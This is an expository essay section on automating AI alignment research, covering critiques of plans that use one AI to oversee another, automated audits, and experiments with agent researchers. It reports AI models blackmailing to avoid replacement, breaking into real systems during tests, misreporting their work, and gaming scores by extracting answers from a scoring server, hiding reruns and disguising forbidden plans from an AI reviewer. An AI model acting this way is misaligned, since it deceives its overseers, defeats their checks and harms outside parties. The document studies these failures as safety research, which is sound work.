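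AI systems have already helped with alignment research without causing a catastrophe, which supports Christiano's view that some usefulness comes before extreme danger. Yudkowsky's claim is about systems able to solve the whole alignment problem, which nobody has built yet.

### Godzilla and Mega-Godzilla

In 2022 Wentworth criticised plans that, like Leike's, use one AI system to help align another, calling them "Godzilla strategies". He took the image from the humorist and computer scientist James Mickens, who had compared using software to correct hardware errors with asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Japan. In Wentworth's version the monsters are AI systems, and one oversees the other, debates with it or helps to design it.

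Alignment researchers often discuss how such a plan might fail, for example because one AI becomes much stronger than the other or the two collude. Wentworth found these discussions useful but feared they made the plans seem more promising than they were. He asked readers to imagine a mayor of Tokyo whose advisers have an answer to every problem the mayor can think of. The mayor should still expect Godzilla to destroy the city, because something the advisers missed will go wrong.

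Wentworth called the plans brittle, meaning that people could not recover from the first unexpected failure. People use an AI overseer, or two debating AIs, because they cannot find the problems themselves, so they will not notice when the AIs miss one. When one AI helps to build another, developers cannot count on having a better test for the second, since they would already have used that test on the first.

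This argument is strongest for systems that could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed a fault. When a current model misses a mistake in an experiment, researchers can often find the mistake later and rerun the experiment.

Many readers objected that engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Data centres keep several copies of each file, and memory chips use extra bits to detect and correct errors. Wentworth replied that storage engineers can rely on information theory, which explains very well how errors arise and how to correct them. He said he would be far more optimistic about one AI overseeing another if alignment had a theory that solid.

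Another commenter added that safety engineering assumes failures are mostly random and independent. A common type of computer memory, for example, stores 64 bits of data with 8 check bits. It corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two, but three flips can corrupt the data undetected. If each bit flips independently with a probability of one in a million, three flips in the same 72 bits have a probability of about six in 100 trillion. Someone who can choose which bits to flip can corrupt the data undetected every time, and a scheming AI would be more like that person than like random noise.

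A more modest proposal was to combine hundreds of different safeguards, including checks for dangerous knowledge inside a model and for unusual use of computers. Even weak safeguards would help if they did not all fail together. Wentworth answered that this is true only if adding a safeguard never makes failure more likely, and an extra AI system might. He mainly objected to plans that rely on one AI to save people from another. He conceded that such a plan might work with good enough interpretability tools, but said its success would then be due to the tools, and people could probably manage without the second AI.

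Other readers argued that weaker parties often gain when stronger ones compete. Customers do better when companies compete for their money, and politicians treat people better when they might lose an election. The plan also might not add a second monster, since developers could divide the computing power meant for one system between two different ones, then reward whichever was more helpful. Wentworth replied that Godzilla has little to gain from human help, and that the same would be true of AI systems once they were somewhat more capable than people.

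His reply assumes that people have little left to offer. But a developer has a lot to offer while it still controls the computers and decides which system to train and run, so competition looks more useful among early automated researchers than among superintelligences. Another commenter noted that competition also does not always favour the weak, since rivals may exploit them more ruthlessly.

The objection closest to Leike's plan was that people could start with something they understand, like an ordinary Tokyo policeman, instead of Godzilla, and use him to help produce a slightly stronger one. If the next step would create a monster, the last trustworthy policeman could warn them. Wentworth imagined the mayor trying to control Godzilla through a chain that began with the policeman and had a hundred creatures in between. He thought the extra steps only gave the plan more ways to fail. The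 reply was that many interlinked chains could survive a broken link, as a city can survive a few corrupt police officers.

This reply depends on each link in the chain having a backup that fails independently of it. If each of a hundred links has a 99% chance of holding, the whole chain holds about 37% of the time. Adding an equally reliable and independent backup to every link raises that to 99%. If the backups always fail for the same reasons as the links they protect, it stays at 37%. Automated researchers built from similar models would probably fall somewhere in between. The chain also needs a trustworthy first link, and developers have to stop when they get a warning.

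One reader complained that Wentworth's argument would rule out every plan, just as someone could reject any aeroplane design because it might fall from the sky. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that if people knew in detail how Godzilla worked, including what enraged him and what put him to sleep, they would have several ways to recover from a mistake.

### How trustworthy do current models look?

In January 2026 Leike was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been, largely because of automated audits. In these audits, Anthropic gives an AI agent a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that faces shutdown unless it harms people. The agent tries to get the model being tested to misbehave, and another model judges the result.

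Several models from around the start of 2025 had made Leike nervous. OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, and most models of that generation would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better in the audits than the Claude models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Anthropic had added training examples and exercises aimed at problems like blackmail, and the rate of such behaviour was close to zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

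A model might do well on a test only because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for signs of this inside its models and removed a training dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice when it was being tested. The resulting model noticed tests less often and also misbehaved less. Leike concluded that test awareness had a small effect compared with the overall improvement. He could not say whether this held for other companies' models.

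Leike called automated auditing the best available measure of alignment, though very imperfect. It uses AI systems to check another AI system, much like the plans Wentworth criticised, but people can still read the transcripts and catch some mistakes. Leike described this as doing alignment "on easy mode". He wrote that once people no longer understand what models are doing, they will be trying to improve an audit score they cannot inspect and do not fully trust.

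The scores may already be too favorable, because Anthropic uses the audits to decide how to improve its models. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considered most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

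Ryan Greenblatt viewed some of the same models much less favourably in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026. He had mostly used Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on long, difficult projects whose results were hard to check. The models often exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems and stopped before they had finished. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. If he then asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually answered at once that it hadn't.

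Greenblatt also had separate copies of the AI review the work. This helped, but reviewers sometimes believed misleading reports, even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Their ratings could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better despite achieving less.

Greenblatt suspected that training had rewarded the models for appearing to succeed on tasks that graders could not check well. He did not think they had a coherent hidden goal or were sabotaging his work on purpose. A model trained this way could be a bad alignment researcher without ever scheming, since so much of the work is hard to check. He expected the problem to hold back safety research more than research on making AI more capable.

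His evidence was mostly his own experience, plus what other users had told him. He deliberately pushed the models close to their limits, and he could not always tell misalignment from lack of ability. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be much rarer within a year, or at least no longer a major obstacle, and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. But he thought something similar would very likely persist on the tasks hardest to check.

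Greenblatt and Leike were measuring different things. A model that refuses to blackmail anyone in an audit can still submit a misleading report after a long research project. For automated alignment research, misleading reports may matter more at first, and Leike's audit results provide little evidence about them.

Later incidents showed that serious misbehaviour had not disappeared either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It searched about 481 million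 transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case involving Claude Mythos 5. Its testers asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In both sets of tests, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards and were asked to break into something, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave while doing research. The tests do show that a plan to keep an AI isolated can fail because of a simple setup mistake.

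In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic tried to estimate the overall danger from its models. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably stop many of the remaining threats. The report also included Claude's review of the assessment. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

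METR's researchers assessed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, judging its evidence and reasoning without running new tests on the models. Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

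Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

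This reason for confidence is hard to apply to an automated alignment researcher, which has to be more capable than today's models to do its job. Anthropic itself warned that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. If either is true, good results from today's models will be a poor guide to the first system that could take over the research.

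## What have AI systems achieved as alignment researchers so far?

Current AI models already do some alignment research. In 2026 Anthropic twice gave teams of Claude agents an alignment problem that a computer could score, and both times the agents outscored human researchers. AI systems have mostly done worse than people on tasks where success was harder to define, such as answering an open research question or choosing between proposals.

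### Weak teachers and strong students

Anthropic took the first problem from the Superalignment team. Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a superintelligence, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model as a stand-in for people and a larger one for superintelligence. In this setup, called weak-to-strong supervision, they trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained the larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes.

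The student could have learned to copy its teacher's mistakes. But Burns and colleagues expected a strong model to know a lot about such tasks already, so even a poor teacher might bring that knowledge out.

They also trained the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for the student. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

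PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

When a model at about the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4, plain training recovered about half of the performance gap between them on language tasks. Adding a reward for confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. But no method worked on every kind of task, and results were particularly poor when the models had to predict which ChatGPT replies people would prefer, the judgement RLHF depends on.

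Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons the real problem may be harder. A superintelligence will probably be very good at predicting how people think, so it may copy its supervisors' mistakes more easily. And GPT-4's training data included plenty of human-level work, whereas a superintelligence's may have no examples of superhuman work.

### Nine agents and one score

PGR makes the problem convenient for AI agents because it lets them find out within hours whether an idea worked. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first set a human baseline. Two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task in which models judge which of two chat replies is better. The teacher and student were small Qwen models with public weights, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters respectively. The researchers' best PGR was 0.23.

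Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, and they shared results and code through a forum. Without the different starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress. A fixed workflow also made them worse, because it stopped them from running small tests before committing to a large experiment.

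The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They started with the researchers' code for the existing methods, and two people working ten hours a day for a week would put in only 140 hours. The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the scoring server, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test.

Results on other tasks are therefore better evidence. Anthropic reported that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

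Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates which of the teacher's labels are probably wrong, partly from the student's own preferences, and trains the student on corrected labels. It had scored 0.78 on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. The gain was small because the model's own preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspected they had measured those preferences badly, since they had only asked the model to choose between A and B, without reasoning first. That is plausible, but so is their more general explanation that the agents exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

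The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept the luckiest of many training runs, extracted correct answers from the scoring server, and ran code that the student was supposed to judge by reading. When the researchers blocked one trick, the agents found others. Some shortcuts worked on the different or harder questions the researchers had set aside to test whether a method generalised. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found, and Wen and colleagues recommended testing future methods on entirely new datasets.

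These results give some support to both sides of the dispute about evaluation. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them, as Leike would predict. They could follow even a method that struck them as alien, which chose training examples by how well the teacher's labels fitted the student's internal grouping of similar examples. But the agents also found loopholes in a score that its designers had worked hard to protect, as Wentworth expects of anything trained or told to maximise a measure.

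Anthropic also chose this problem because a weak-to-strong method that worked on many kinds of tasks could help train agents to judge research that has no score. The agents have not found such a method.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved to a more practical problem, training misbehaviour out of a model, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that already had public tests, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). They considered such work safer to automate, citing the warning by Bowkis and colleagues that fuzzy work can hide errors.

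For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper about its proposed method, trained a small model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring. It had to finish the paper before seeing the score, so it could not invent a justification afterwards. Chen and colleagues banned training on test data and copying a stronger model's behaviour, and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

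A method's score was the geometric mean, across three to five tests, of the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. Using a geometric mean lowers the score of methods that do poorly on any one test. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third scores 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57%.

Across the ten failures, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For every failure, their top methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues used that test to choose which methods to try on larger models and in automated audits of up to five turns of conversation. The gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and audit results improved for almost every failure. The audits are the cleanest evidence in this part of the study because nobody had used them to choose the methods.

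Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

But the researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents revised theirs many times, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The size of the advantage also depends on which human proposals are used for comparison. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, against 20% for the average human proposal. The best human proposal came much closer, and Anthropic puts Claude's advantage over it at 20%.

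The agents' results are also biased upward, because each is the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about two points, the highest score would be about five points too high on average. The human results have less of this bias because there were only a few ideas for each failure. This bias does not affect the results of the agents' top methods on the unseen test.

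Human guidance did not seem to help. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. But the agents relied heavily on published human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a known technique. The agents were good at finding a promising method and improving it, which is useful but does not require a new idea.

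Another experiment came closer to Leike's plan of having one system help align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had found a set of only about 2,400 examples that brought the model's score to 65% on audits of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audits, the two models were close in general ability, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further reinforcement learning.

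Chen and colleagues also searched the records of all 1,601 runs for cheating and excluded 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others had imitated the format of the tests in their training data, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure. The true rate could be higher, since the search relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. They warned that an agent more determined to get a high score might hide its cheating better.

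### Research that has no score

In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike wrote that Claude was writing code and reading transcripts at Anthropic, and could run standard experiments mostly by itself, such as evaluating a model or fine-tuning it on examples. He added that the models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team gives to job candidates.

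He was less satisfied with the work on hard fuzzy tasks. His colleagues had spent much of 2025 on ways to supervise such tasks without making much progress. They did not know why, but their best guess was that reasoning does not help with the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable answers, so methods meant to improve reasoning would not improve performance on them.

Leike did not think this would necessarily delay automation, because researchers can measure progress in many areas. PGR works for scalable oversight as well as for weak-to-strong supervision, and automated attacks can test safeguards against misbehaving models. In other areas, he thought people could write a marking scheme, let agents optimise for it and tighten it whenever a loophole appeared. If models lacked research taste, a sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, they could try many more ideas and replicate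 the most interesting results. People could also keep making those decisions themselves, since doing so took up only a very small part of the working day.

But a small share of the time spent on a project can determine most of its value. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents make all the decisions. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as if for a conference.

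The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human reviewers, and the agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing course. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the length limit for the paper.

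Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same problems, so the choice of model probably didn't cause them.

The research group Epoch AI got a similar result with a more objective measure. In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), it gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, although their reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading.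 Sol's report did not mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Newer models that already knew the paper did better but still fell short, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

Epoch's task and Anthropic's experiments were both scored, but they differed in other ways. Anthropic's agents worked on problems where they could combine and improve many known techniques, and quickly test each attempt. Epoch asked for something as good as a particular new discovery.

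The most favourable evidence on research judgement comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). Models designed experiments and interpreted the results on eight AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments for both models and people. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of GPU time to match what an expert achieved in 40. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times, so the advantage could be small.

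This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the research problems themselves and made the tasks easy to check, with quick feedback. At least one task involved making models resist hostile prompts, so the results cover some alignment work.

Models do worse at judging alignment research before anyone has carried it out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 reached 69% when the two proposals addressed different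 questions.

The human figure is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark includes only pairs of proposals that researchers, after discussion, confidently judged to be clearly different in quality. Before discussion, researchers agreed an estimated 53% of the time. If experts agree so little about which proposals are good, developers will struggle to find reliable judgements to train a model on.

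Designing evaluations is also still mostly human work. Wen and colleagues expected it to become the main bottleneck once agents could easily produce and test ideas. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests of AI research ability in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which matters for the conceptual research that Carlsmith wanted to leave until later. Neither of Anthropic's experiments required agents to combine many findings into a judgement of whether a system is safe, the step that most worries Bowkis and colleagues.

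The newest models also fall short in ordinary office work. Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

AI has sped up AI development despite these weaknesses. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. The estimate is also for capabilities, so it does not show whether alignment research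 has sped up as much.
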